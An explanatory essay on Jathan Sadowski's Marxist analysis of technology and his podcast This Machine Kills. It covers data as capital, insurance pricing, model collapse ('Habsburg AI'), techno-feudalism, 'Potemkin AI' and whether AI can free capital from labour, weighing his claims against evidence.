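# Jathan Sadowski's political economy of technology and the podcast This Machine Kills

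## Sadowski, the podcast and the Marxist ideas behind both

Jathan Sadowski is a Marxist scholar of technology at Monash University in Melbourne. He works in political economy, the study of how production, ownership and power shape one another. He studies who owns the digital industry's systems, who profits from them and who has to live with them. He has written two books for general readers, *Too Smart* (2020) and *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025). Since 2020 he has also hosted the podcast This Machine Kills with the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr.

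### The academic and the podcast

Sadowski grew up in Mississippi and South Dakota among tradespeople. In *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, he told Hendrix (2025) that his father was a shipyard electrician, his stepfather was a carpenter and mason, and he was the first in his family to go to college. In high school he persuaded his science teacher to give him welding lessons over lunch. He received his doctorate from Arizona State University in 2016, according to his Monash University profile. *Jathan Sadowski*, an author page on the books website 49th Shelf, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow in smart cities at the University of Sydney.

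Sadowski was a research fellow at Monash when MIT Press published *Too Smart*, his book about smart technology, meaning everyday things fitted with sensors, software and network connections. According to Monash University's *Book release*, he follows this technology through the self, the home and the city, and argues that two aims drive it, extracting data and extending control. He is now a senior lecturer and holds a Future Fellowship, an Australian Research Council grant for mid-career researchers.

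The podcast began in the summer of 2020, during the Covid lockdowns. Kevin Crane, who reviewed Sadowski's second book for the British socialist site Counterfire, remembers it as part of a new wave of left-wing commentary on technology that had come "frustratingly late". Jereme Brown produces it. The hosts describe it as "a podcast about technology and political economy" and as "agitprop against innovation and capital". Some episodes are free, and paying subscribers on Patreon get a premium episode every week. The podcast app Castbox listed 474 episodes in April 2026, and the hosts were still releasing new ones in June.

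The first episode of This Machine Kills was about the ties between technology companies and police departments, which the hosts described in their notes, in a tone typical of the show, as "a big party full of the worst people on the planet". The two hosts usually argue through a few news stories or a long report, or interview a writer, a researcher or a union member. Their subjects vary widely, and in 2026 included fertiliser shortages, Chinese manufacturing, and the millions of illegal vapes seized at Australia's border.

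Crane describes Ongweso as an anarchist, so the show brings together two traditions of the left. Ongweso writes a newsletter called The Tech Bubble and goes every year to the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, then tells listeners what companies were selling there. Many episodes start with material that a labour or finance reporter would use. One of the first examined Uber's earnings reports, and another examined the document that the data-analysis company Palantir filed before selling shares to the public. In January 2026 the hosts talked to two members of a Californian health workers' union about its contract dispute with the hospital group Kaiser Permanente over AI. This approach gives the show company accounts and workplace disputes to discuss, which Sadowski's theory alone would not. The notes seldom credit a point to one host, so how much of this comes from Ongweso is partly a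 guess.

### Capital, surplus value and rent

The theory comes from Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867), and a few of its terms come up constantly. A commodity is something people make to sell. A carpenter who sells a chair and buys food with the money starts and finishes with something useful, a sequence Marx wrote as C-M-C (commodity, money, commodity). A capitalist starts with money, buys commodities and sells the result for more money. Marx wrote this as M-C-M′, where M′ is larger than M. Unlike the carpenter's sequence, which ends when he eats the food, this one has no natural end, because the capitalist can use M′ as the next M. Marx called money or goods used in this way capital.

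Marx argued that all profit comes from the value workers add beyond their wages. Suppose the owner of a shirt workshop spends $600 a day on cloth, thread and wear on the sewing machines, and $400 on wages. The day's shirts sell for $1,400. In Marx's account, the cloth and machines pass on to the shirts only the $600 they cost, so he called that part of the outlay constant capital. The workers add $800 of new value over an eight-hour day. They cover their own wages in the first four hours, and the $400 they add in the last four goes to the owner. Marx called this $400 surplus value. He called wages variable capital because that part of the outlay comes back larger.

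Now suppose a better machine lets half the workers make the same number of shirts. The owner spends $800 on machinery and materials and $200 on wages. The first workshop to install the machine does well because it produces more cheaply than its rivals and can still sell at close to the old price. That advantage disappears once every workshop has the machine. If the remaining workers still spend half the day covering their wages, the surplus is $200 on an outlay of $1,000, and the owner's return has dropped from 40% to 20%. So each owner has reason to replace workers, although in this theory workers are the only source of new value. Sadowski calls the imagined way out a "perpetual value machine", which would yield endless surplus value without workers.

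Rent is income from controlling access to something. If a landlord who makes no shirts charges the workshop $100 a day for the building, the money comes out of the $400 surplus in the original example, and the workshop's owner keeps $300. Sadowski applies the idea to companies that used to sell a product and now charge a subscription for it, and he insists that such landlords have always been part of capitalism.

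The whole example depends on the premise that only labour adds new value, which most economists have rejected since the late nineteenth century. They explain prices by what buyers will pay and what it costs to make one more unit, and they count machines and land as productive too. In *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, a mostly admiring review in a communication journal, Forelle (2026) finds it disappointing that Sadowski keeps so close to Marxist theory without reflecting on its weaknesses. Some of his claims don't need the premise. Someone with no view about where value comes from can still think that owners choose machines to cut the wage bill, or that a company can charge heavily for access because its customers have nowhere else to go. Sadowski's claims about what automation can never do depend on the premise much more.

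### Insurance and the chapter on risk

From 2022 to 2024, Sadowski held an Australian Research Council fellowship to study "insurtech", the industry's word for technology built for insurers, such as trackers in cars and software that settles claims. He combined market research with ethnography, which means spending time among the people one studies, according to Monash University's *Everyday Insurtech*.

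The chapter on risk in *The Mechanic and the Luddite* grew out of the same interest. Insurance pools money so that members can recover after a shock. Insurers have always had some reason to exclude the people most likely to claim, but according to Crane, Sadowski argues that digital records have turned this into a mania. An insurer that knows enough about each customer can set each one a separate price, and the customers then no longer share one another's risks. Crane adds that senior people in the industry have publicly worried about a future where only those who don't need insurance can afford it.

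Suppose an insurer covers 100 houses, each of which would cost $100,000 to repair after a flood. Ninety stand on a hill and have a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding in any year. Ten stand by a river and have a 1-in-20 chance. The expected damage is $59,000 a year, however the insurer sets its prices. To cover it, leaving aside costs and profit, the insurer can charge every owner $590 a year, or it can charge $100 on the hill and $5,000 by the river.

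The example also suggests that "undoing the pool" is a little too strong. A riverside household paying $5,000 is still insured against a loss of $100,000 and still shares that risk with the other nine, but it no longer gets help from the households on the hill. The pool disappears altogether only if predictions get so good that the premium approaches the loss or, more realistically, if the riverside households can't pay and drop out.

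Sadowski had worked out the argument in more detail early in 2020, in *Draining the Risk Pool*, an essay for the magazine Real Life. He describes insurers controlling their customers through policy conditions, discounts for accepting a tracker, and detailed personal profiles. His strongest example is the American car insurer Progressive, which reported in 2012 that its tracking device was bringing it close to pricing on "the statistics of one". He also points out that insurers need only a correlation. If people who drink coffee after five in the afternoon make more claims, the insurer can charge them more without knowing why. Forelle finds a similar complaint in the 2025 chapter, that machine-learning models make risk scores look neutral while hiding how they reach them, and that people who start out disadvantaged stay that way.

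His fullest academic statement is *Total life insurance* (2024), an article in *Social Studies of Science*. From his mixed-methods research on the insurance industry, he drew six "logics" that he thinks guide it: ubiquitous intermediation, continuous interaction, total integration, hyper-personalization, actuarial discrimination and dynamic reaction. In plainer words, insurers want to keep devices and apps between themselves and the customer at all times, join up the data, treat each person differently and adjust as they go. Sadowski presents the six as a framework for further study, based on the industry's long-held ambitions as well as its existing capabilities. The article is good evidence of where insurers would like to go, but it does not measure how many policies already work this way.

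Insurers have a serious reply, which is in part that careful drivers shouldn't have to pay for reckless ones. Australia's Actuaries Institute, which Sadowski quotes in the essay, holds that individual pricing makes premiums fairer because they reflect each person's risk more closely. Philosophers call this standard "actuarial fairness", and Crooked Timber's *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* contrasts it with "solidaristic" insurance. The post concedes that actuarial pricing may leave some people with very high risks without any offer at all. Sadowski objects that the standard holds people accountable for their numbers whether those come from choice, poverty or bad luck. His objection is stronger against individual pricing in flood or health insurance than against a surcharge for speeding.

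The insurers' argument from competition is harder to answer. If one company charges all 100 houses $590, a rival can offer the houses on the hill $150 and take those ninety good customers. The first company is left with the houses by the river and has to charge them $5,000 anyway. Economists call this adverse selection, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists it among the main reasons insurers monitor their customers. But this helps Sadowski as much as it hurts him, because it means that only a rule binding on every company can keep all the houses in one pool, and he ends his essay by calling for regulation that makes insurers "dumber, not smarter".

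A flat premium also gives people no reason to reduce their risk, whether by raising the floor of their house or going for a run. Vitality's *The largest behavior change study on physical activity* reports on research by RAND Europe covering more than 400,000 people. Members who combined the insurer's rewards with an Apple Watch were 34% more active than those without the watch, or 4.8 extra active days a month. For the Australian version of the programme, Shared Value Project's *Shared Value Innovation* reports 16% lower mortality and, among engaged members, about 7% lower hospital claims. These are the promoters' own summaries, and people who join a fitness scheme and stick with it were probably healthier to begin with, so the mortality figure in particular proves little. The rise in activity is easier to believe. Sadowski wrote a paper on Vitality's "moral economy" with Kelly Lewis and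 Zofia Bednarz, and he and Lewis discuss it in *Data, Dollars, Decisions* (2024), an episode of the ADM+S research centre's podcast.

The best challenge to his forecast is *Personalizing solidarity?* (2019), a study of fitness trackers in American health insurance. It finds the fear of personalised pricing "plausible on the surface" but much less so given the rules. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, bars insurers in the individual market from pricing on health status, even if they have tracker data. The article agrees with Sadowski on the principle, since it questions whether a fully personalised product would even qualify as insurance. It disagrees with him about whether such products are coming, and on American health insurance it is more convincing. Sadowski's worry has more force where the law lets insurers price each house or driver more freely.

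Sadowski has since turned to housing. His Future Fellowship, worth A$1.1 million and running from 2026 to the end of 2029, is about climate change and the growing number of Australians who can't afford home or flood cover. He plans to combine fieldwork with technical analysis of how reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, produce and use risk data. He calls the insurance problem "both an economic and a governance crisis" in Monash University's *Monash researcher awarded $1.1M ARC Future Fellowship to tackle climate insurance crisis*. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026), an American legal paper, similarly finds that home insurers reduce climate risk in some ways, worsen it in others and shift it between people, and that their effect depends heavily on the incentives policymakers set.

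### Articles, books and episodes in order

In its early period, the podcast can be read as a humorous presentation of Sadowski's existing scholarship. *Too Smart*, the insurance essay and his 2019 article on data as a form of capital all came out before the first episode. In the first months, the hosts linked his article "The Internet of Landlords" under an episode on subscriptions. An episode on cities from autumn 2020 "builds on two academic articles Jathan recently wrote", according to its notes, and explains the stages by which technology companies move from overseeing a city's government to running its services and then owning its space.

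In other early episodes, Wendy Liu, author of *Abolish Silicon Valley*, explained venture capital, the economic historian Aaron Benanav discussed automation, and the hosts drew on the sociologist Erik Olin Wright to discuss utopias. *The Mechanic and the Luddite* appeared more than four years later, with chapters on Marxist theory, innovation and venture capital, data, labour, landlords, risk, and the future. Crane calls it a "distillation" of ideas that Sadowski had been developing on the show. That description fits the material on venture capital and utopias well, since the hosts had discussed both in 2020. It fits the risk chapter less well, because Sadowski had published the core of that argument before the podcast existed. The podcast thus grew out of his scholarship and later contributed to his second book.

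Sadowski himself distinguishes the books differently. *Too Smart*, he told Hendrix, was a "give a person a fish" book, which gives readers conclusions about what is wrong with a technology. He wanted the second book to teach them to fish, by showing how he gets from a machine to the relations of ownership and work behind it. The mechanic in the second book's title knows how a machine works, and the Luddite asks whom it serves and whether it should exist.

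He and Ongweso practise this on the podcast, drawing on the week's news. In March 2026 they discussed an Australian algorithm that helps decide how much home care older people get, after 800 of them had applied for a review. They objected in the episode notes that an "unchallengeable" system of rules had turned human experts into "vestigial organs", which is close to the complaint in the risk chapter. They also asked who was being paid, and put the privatisation contracts at more than $1 billion.

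## The claim that data is a form of capital

Companies once deleted much of their data, or never collected it, because storing it seemed a poor investment. Now they gather as much as they can, including data they have no plan to use. In *When data is capital* (2019), an article in the journal Big Data & Society, Sadowski argues that they do this because they treat data as capital, something to accumulate without end.

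### Data as capital in the 2019 article

He sets this answer against two common views. In the first, data is a raw material, "the new oil", which companies refine into products. In Marx's terms, this would make data constant capital, like the cloth in a shirt workshop. Sadowski objects that oil exists before anyone drills for it, whereas someone has to decide what data to record and build the equipment to record it. He would replace "data mining" with "data manufacturing". In the second view, data is a commodity that people make without pay whenever they post, search or go running with a tracker, and that companies sell to advertisers. Sadowski replies that data isn't always a commodity, since a company can hold it for years without selling it.

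Sadowski instead draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people hold kinds of capital besides money. A university degree or a circle of well-placed friends can bring in an income, but only "in certain conditions". For example, a degree in mining engineering earns little in a country that has closed its mines. Sadowski thinks data works the same way. A record of when one household opens its fridge is worth almost nothing, but a grocer with a delivery service might pay for a million such records. The return can also be power, as when a city government uses data to direct traffic.

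Sadowski takes the idea of an endless cycle of accumulation from Marx. Companies make products that produce data, build servers to hold it, and make more products that produce more data. Sadowski argues that this cycle continues even if the conditions for turning the data into money never arise. His best evidence is a remark by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google and Baidu. Ng told a Stanford audience in 2017 that large companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data".

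Ng added that the companies then make money from the data through a different product, which is only a longer route to profit. A company that cares only about profit also has good reason to keep data with no known use. If storage costs $1,000 a year and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a use worth $1 million, keeping the data is worth $10,000 a year on average. Hoarding data therefore doesn't show that accumulation has become an end in itself.

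Sadowski announces five ways in which data yields value and then lists six:

- Companies profile and target people, as advertisers, credit bureaus and political consultants do.
- They make systems more efficient, for example with sensors on factory machines. Amazon has patented a wristband that tracks where warehouse workers' hands are.
- People and governments manage and control things, from a diet to a city's traffic.
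- Analysts estimate probabilities. HunchLab, a tool for predicting crime, used the phases of the moon among dozens of other factors.
- Engineers build services that can't run without data, such as Uber, and also AI systems.
- Owners protect the value of buildings and machines, because sensors can help them last longer.

The list supports his case against the second view, because most of these companies never need to sell their data. But it gives little support to the idea that companies collect data regardless of use, because every item on it is a way of using data.

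### The refrigerator and the washing machine

Sadowski illustrates the idea with a smart refrigerator. Besides keeping food cold, it records which brands a household buys, what it eats and when, and what is about to run out. The manufacturer can then show targeted advertisements, recommend sponsored recipes or order more milk. It might sell the refrigerator at cost to get it into more kitchens.

Sadowski finds evidence for this in a trade dispute. In 2017 the American manufacturer Whirlpool asked the US government for protection against LG and Samsung. By his account, Whirlpool wanted to make its money from selling appliances, while its Korean rivals could sell theirs cheaply because they expected to benefit from the data the appliances would collect.

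The public record supports this much less than Sadowski suggests. The petition concerned large residential washers, and all four commissioners at the US International Trade Commission, which heard the case, agreed that imports had seriously injured the American industry (USITC, 2017). Whirlpool (2017) complained of "country hopping" to evade US trade laws. The journalist Adam Davidson offered the explanation about data in a New Yorker column, *A Washing Machine That Tells the Future* (2017). He argued that Samsung and LG had learned from Amazon to push prices down and profit later. He gave no figures for what either company earned from data, and he noted that Whirlpool made smart appliances too. His explanation is a plausible guess about strategy, but it doesn't establish why the Korean washers were cheap.

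Samsung has since put advertisements on the screens of its Family Hub fridges as a trial (Samsung, 2025). Owners can switch the advertisements off. The company describes them as "contextual or non-personal" and says that the fridges don't track consumers. Some of these fridges can recognise 37 fresh foods and up to 50 packaged ones, so they can produce the kind of data Sadowski had in mind. If Samsung's description is accurate, though, the company is renting out space on a kitchen screen, much as a landlord rents out a billboard, and not selling knowledge of what is in the fridge.

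### Consent, compensation and control

Sadowski considers much of what companies call data collection to be data extraction, because they take data without meaningful consent or fair compensation. On consent, he points to standard contracts that users must accept in full or go without the service. He cites an estimate, reported in 2012, that reading the privacy policies a person comes across in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. He argues that we call it theft when someone takes a thing without consent, and that it makes no moral difference if the thing is information.

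To judge compensation, Sadowski asks what a company gives people for their data and how much less that is worth than what the company gains. Data brokers, which compile profiles of people and sell them, usually give those people nothing. Facebook and Google give a free service, and Sadowski concedes that some people find this fair. To show the size of the gap, he cites a 2016 estimate that brokers took in $200 billion a year. Divided among the 7.4 billion people then alive, that comes to about $27 each, before subtracting the brokers' costs. Payments of that size would change very little. Sadowski also notes that one person's data is worth little while the data of millions is worth a great deal. This supports collective control of data better than it supports individual payment.

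His theory is less consistent here. He says that companies draw surplus value from the "digital labour" of their users. This returns to the second view, that data is the product of users' work, which he had offered to improve on a few pages earlier.

In *Too Smart*, Sadowski gives examples of control, the other aim of smart technology. Victoria Battista, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, picks out some of them in *When Big Brother gets smart* (2021). A company repossesses a leased car remotely, and the engine cuts out on the highway. Handheld scanners time warehouse workers, and the results determine their pay. A smart thermostat can help a utility decide when to charge more. New Orleans quietly installed a policing system from Palantir that also covered the everyday lives of law-abiding people.

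The car is a better example than the fridge. The leasing company doesn't have to sell data or accumulate it endlessly, because its power comes from the switch that can disable the car. Battista is largely persuaded by the book, though she observes that Sadowski's descriptions "dance between reality and potentiality".

Sadowski proposes three remedies: everyday resistance to data collection, a say for workers and users in what engineers design, and public oversight of data. His readers disagree about the third. Battista takes him to want personal information protected as private property. In *Too Smart*, a Spanish summary on a Mexican university's website, cristobalrn (2020) writes that Sadowski wants data treated as a public asset and used for the common good. The Spanish reading fits better with Sadowski's 2019 article. There he suggested limiting how much data a company may hold, which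 he compared to capital controls, and raised the possibility of running parts of the data economy as public infrastructure.

### The 2025 chapter and uneven extraction

In the data chapter of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Sadowski repeats that collecting data has become an end in itself and criticizes how companies treat the data they collect. According to Forelle, he argues that companies hide their methods, so outsiders can't understand or respond to the problems that follow. The people who build models enjoy prestige, while those who clean and prepare the data get little recognition. Crane points out a contradiction: companies call data precious, yet they fill their models with material that is wrong, out of date or copyrighted by someone else.

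Forelle's main objection to the book is that Sadowski makes too little use of feminist, decolonial and disability scholarship, which could have shown how sexism, racism, imperialism and ableism support these systems. Sadowski had partly acknowledged the problem in a 2019 article. He wrote that government agencies and financial institutions track poor people of colour more closely, and that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour because developers trained it mostly on white men's faces, but he left the subject to others because it was beyond the article's scope. He did write a little about empire, describing the subsidised internet services that Facebook and Google offered in India and Africa as a way to reach new sources of data.

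The omission weakens the theory as well as the coverage. If companies want all data from all sources, it is hard to see why they record some people constantly and leave others out. An explanation has to include who the police watch, who the engineers designed for and who has the means to refuse.

### Habsburg AI

Sadowski's best-known phrase about data, "Habsburg AI", is older than the book. In February 2023 he tweeted that he had coined it on the podcast for a system trained so heavily on other systems' output that it becomes an "inbred mutant". Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026), a history of the metaphor, explains that the Spanish Habsburgs married cousins and nieces for generations and died out in 1700. In 2024 Sadowski told the news agency AFP that the term "has aged very well", in *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*, a report carried by The Guardian Nigeria.

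Researchers call the process model collapse, and rare things disappear first. Suppose an unusual word appears once in 1,000 sentences. If a model learns exactly how common the word is and writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none of them contains the word is 37%. A second model trained only on those sentences would then never learn it. After ten such rounds, about 84% of the words that started out this rare would be gone. Developers would lose none of them if they kept the original sentences in the training data.

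Much depends on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, model collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replaces real data in each generation. Keeping even 1% of the real data changes this result. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that many prominent predictions assume developers discard their old data each time, which doesn't match how leading companies work, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

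Experiments also count against the idea that all machine-written text harms the models trained on it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same level of error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did notably worse. The study tested only one round of training, so it doesn't show what happens after many generations, and its models were much smaller than the leading ones.

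*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This is compatible with the reassuring results, because a model that stops improving doesn't necessarily get worse.

Developers now have more machine-written text to avoid. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Plenty of human writing remains, since the share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard remedy is to keep anchoring the training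 data in human writing.

Sadowski recognized the danger of a closed loop early. But developers haven't closed the loop, and their models have kept improving through 2026, so "Habsburg AI" has not held up as well as he thinks as a forecast about AI in general. The research does imply that people who control large stores of human writing have something valuable to sell.

### Surveillance capitalism, techno-feudalism and landlords

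Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", identifies who buys data products and what they buy, which Sadowski's general drive to accumulate does not. She argues that Google discovered in the early 2000s that it was collecting more behavioural data than it needed to improve its service. It could use the surplus to predict what people would do and sell those predictions to advertisers. Other companies followed, and found they could predict behaviour better if they also influenced it. Zuboff regards this as a rogue form of capitalism.

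Sadowski quoted Zuboff with approval in 2019. In 2025 he told Hendrix that Zuboff's argument implies capitalism corrupted technology companies, when in his view the companies were never separate from capitalism. If he is right, ending the surveillance would leave the underlying problem of ownership in place. Sadowski's and Zuboff's positions are closer in practice, since he also wants regulators to restrict what companies collect.

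Sadowski disagrees with Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, about rent. Varoufakis argues that capitalism has already given way to techno-feudalism. He describes Amazon as more like a private estate than a market, with an owner who takes a cut of what other companies sell there and users who improve the estate for free by supplying data.

Sadowski argues in his chapter on landlords that rentiers have always been part of capitalism. Crane illustrates the point with Bill Gates, who bought an operating system, licensed it to IBM and collected royalties. This made him unusually rich, but it was an ordinary property deal. "The cloud" is also physical property, and its owners charge for its use. Forelle adds that companies use one-sided terms of service to capture value others have created. Sadowski also sees a political danger in calling these practices feudal, because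 it suggests that real capitalism, without the landlords, would be dynamic and efficient, as libertarians already argue.

Gates's royalties show that capitalism can include rent, but Varoufakis could accept that and still say that rent now dominates. The investment boom is better evidence for Sadowski. He told Hendrix that Goldman Sachs expected close to a trillion dollars of spending on AI infrastructure within a few years. Companies have to spend like that when they fear their rivals, unlike a lord with a secure estate, which suggests that capitalist competition continues.

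### Capital, asset or input

Kean Birch, a Canadian scholar whom Sadowski cites on one-sided contracts, more modestly treats data as an asset, meaning something its holder can own or control and expects to draw income from. Economists use a still plainer word, "input", for anything a company uses to make its product. Calling data capital is worthwhile only if it explains something that "asset" and "input" don't. The text that developers use to train AI is a good test because some of it now has a price.

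In the documents for its 2024 share sale, the discussion site Reddit reported data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Its users had been writing the posts for free since 2005. This fits Sadowski's borrowing from Bourdieu well, since the posts could be turned into money once AI developers wanted them. But Reddit also had to stop companies from copying the posts in bulk without paying, a step that the term "asset" emphasizes. The same applies to News Corp, whose deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to a 2024 report in its own Wall Street Journal. Both companies charge for access, which Sadowski would call rent.

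Books provide the clearest case of extraction. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors hadn't consented, and Anthropic offered them compensation only after they sued. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, so the settlement was for the piracy. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. Sadowski prefers a tougher remedy. He praised Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for making companies delete algorithms they had built on illicit data.

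A licence can pass the test of consent. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for three years of AI training, and let them refuse. Reddit's users got no such offer, because they had already licensed their posts to the company by accepting its terms. Although both groups wrote the material, HarperCollins's authors still held rights that a buyer had to respect. Calling data an "asset" explains this difference better than calling it "capital", because "asset" draws attention to who holds those rights.

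AI developers want the text as an input because they expect it to improve their models. Calling data "capital" adds the claim that companies keep accumulating it whether or not they can use it. To support that claim, Sadowski would need examples of companies that keep collecting data when they expect the cost to exceed any return, and he hasn't produced any. His complaint about extraction doesn't depend on the claim, because someone who calls Reddit's archive an asset can still object that the people who wrote it had no say in the sale and no share of the $203 million.

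## The claim that AI cannot free capital from labour

AI developers use the data they gather to build systems that do some of people's work. In the labour chapter of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Sadowski calls AI the latest attempt at a perpetual value machine. He told Hendrix in January 2025 that the hope of doing without workers "underpins so much of the investment and the hype". He said that owners need workers to create value, but workers want wages and time off and complain about sixteen-hour days.

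Sadowski makes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that investors put money into AI because they hope for profit without workers. The second is that many systems sold as automatic depend on people whom the customer never sees. The third is that no machine can create value without labour, so the investors are bound to be disappointed. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could rely on hidden workers to run its chatbot today and still manage without them in five years.

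### Venture capital and the hope of profit without workers

Venture capitalists raise money from pension funds and rich people and buy shares in young companies. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups and nine fail, the tenth has to return more than $100 million for the fund to profit, so the fund looks for companies that could grow enormously. Software companies suit it because they can often serve a million more customers without hiring many more people.

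According to Crane, Sadowski argues that the US government deliberately fostered venture capitalists after the Second World War so that an industry built with public money would pass into private hands. Tax breaks and favourable laws still limit their losses. Forelle writes that Sadowski sees venture capital funds as a way for the wealthy to avoid tax, and thinks the funds have almost completely failed to deliver the progress they promise. He calls the result "innovation realism". In a review of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Zorman (2025) says Sadowski adapted the phrase from the cultural critic Mark Fisher to describe an industry that cannot imagine developing technology any other way.

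Crane concludes that venture capitalists enjoy "investment without risk". This goes too far, since a fund loses its investors' money if all its startups fail. The history also explains only part of the AI boom, because the largest investments in 2026 come from companies that were already among the world's richest.

There is some evidence for the motive. In early 2026, the hosts of This Machine Kills discussed an article about an AI company that used billboards in San Francisco to tell people that workers were disposable. But a company can want to cut its wage bill without hoping to abolish wages, and investors have other reasons to invest in AI. Sadowski himself wrote in 2018 that AI promised owners exponential growth and greater efficiency as well as lower labour costs.

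### Spending and demand

Sadowski also told Hendrix that AI is "supply-driven, not demand-driven". He argued that consumers wanted far too little of it to justify the investment. In his view, the demand came from the companies building AI and from management consultants, who warned clients they would be left behind.

Sales have since grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (a year's sales at the current rate) by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July, which shows that there is substantial demand for AI.

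The suppliers are spending much more than that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts third-quarter spending by the four companies other than SpaceX at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

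A data centre earns money for years, and its owner has customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic, so comparing the $828 billion directly with the $100 billion would be misleading. If the equipment lasted five years, the 2026 purchases would cost about $166 billion a year, before electricity and wages. As Sadowski said, the companies are building well ahead of today's sales. Whether that is foolish depends on how much further sales grow.

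It is less clear that the customers are making money. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, only 39% of respondents reported any effect on their company's operating profit. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it had no reason to play down the benefits. The chief economist of the investment company Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Sadowski was wrong about how much AI people would buy, but he may be right that some companies buy it because they fear being left behind. These findings fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with companies still learning to use AI.

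### Potemkin AI

In his 2018 essay *Potemkin AI*, published in Real Life, Sadowski used the title phrase to name the practice of selling human work as machine work. The name refers to a Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. Sadowski's model is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine from 1770 with a human chess master hidden in the cabinet. The inventor opened the cabinet doors before each match to show the audience the gears.

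Facebook's M is one of his modern cases. The company promoted it as a personal assistant, but it relied on people to do the work, and Facebook closed it in 2018. Another is the Chinese police's surveillance network. Sadowski quotes a New York Times report that teams of people were still sorting through photos and data by hand, in systems the police hoped to run with AI one day. The authorities were telling the public that the high-tech system was already in place. He thinks Facebook's kind of deception is for profit, while the police's gives them power because people behave differently if they believe a tireless machine is watching them.

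He also includes Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people to do small tasks such as labelling pictures. One study put the median wage at about $2 an hour. Amazon does little to hide the human work, since it named the service after the hoax, but Sadowski objects that the website lets customers give orders to people as if they were running a program.

This stretches the idea. A claim of automation is false if a person secretly answers in place of an automated assistant, but labelling pictures to train a system doesn't make it fake, just as building a washing machine doesn't make the machine fake. Zorman reports that the 2025 book includes both data labelling and content moderation, much of it outsourced to poorer countries. These workers may have a strong case for better pay, but their work doesn't show that the finished system can't run without them.

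Sadowski's essay allows for this. He wrote that Mechanical Turk was "buying time for innovation to finally arrive", and called Potemkin AI a placeholder. In *Vectors for Workers*, the Marxist philosopher Pasquinelli (2025) argues that engineers design machines by copying the way people have already divided up a job. On this account, the hidden workers behind Potemkin AI supply the pattern for the system that replaces them. Workers on Mechanical Turk, for example, helped to build ImageNet, an early collection of labelled pictures for training AI.

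Developers have since published figures on how much their systems do alone. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, had finished without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were very uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

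Anthropic also says that Claude writes most of the company's code. That doesn't mean Claude does most of a programmer's job, because someone still has to decide what the program should do and whether it works.

In these cases, no hidden workers are doing the AI's work. Some products may still be Potemkin AI, but the label no longer describes the leading systems. Crane gives a weaker version of the argument, that even the most advanced models need some human input to be reliable. That was still true in September 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that people set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. But a company that needs people only to choose the tasks and check the results may need far fewer of them than one that needs people to do everything.

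The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, well above most salaries. In Marx's terms, the company is shifting its spending from wages to machinery, as he expected owners to do.

### Why a profitable AI company proves little

Even if AI agents could finish every task, that would not disprove Sadowski's claim about value, because the claim depends on Marx's premise that only labour adds new value. Crane concludes that capital is nothing but accumulated surplus labour, so if labour became worthless, capital would too.

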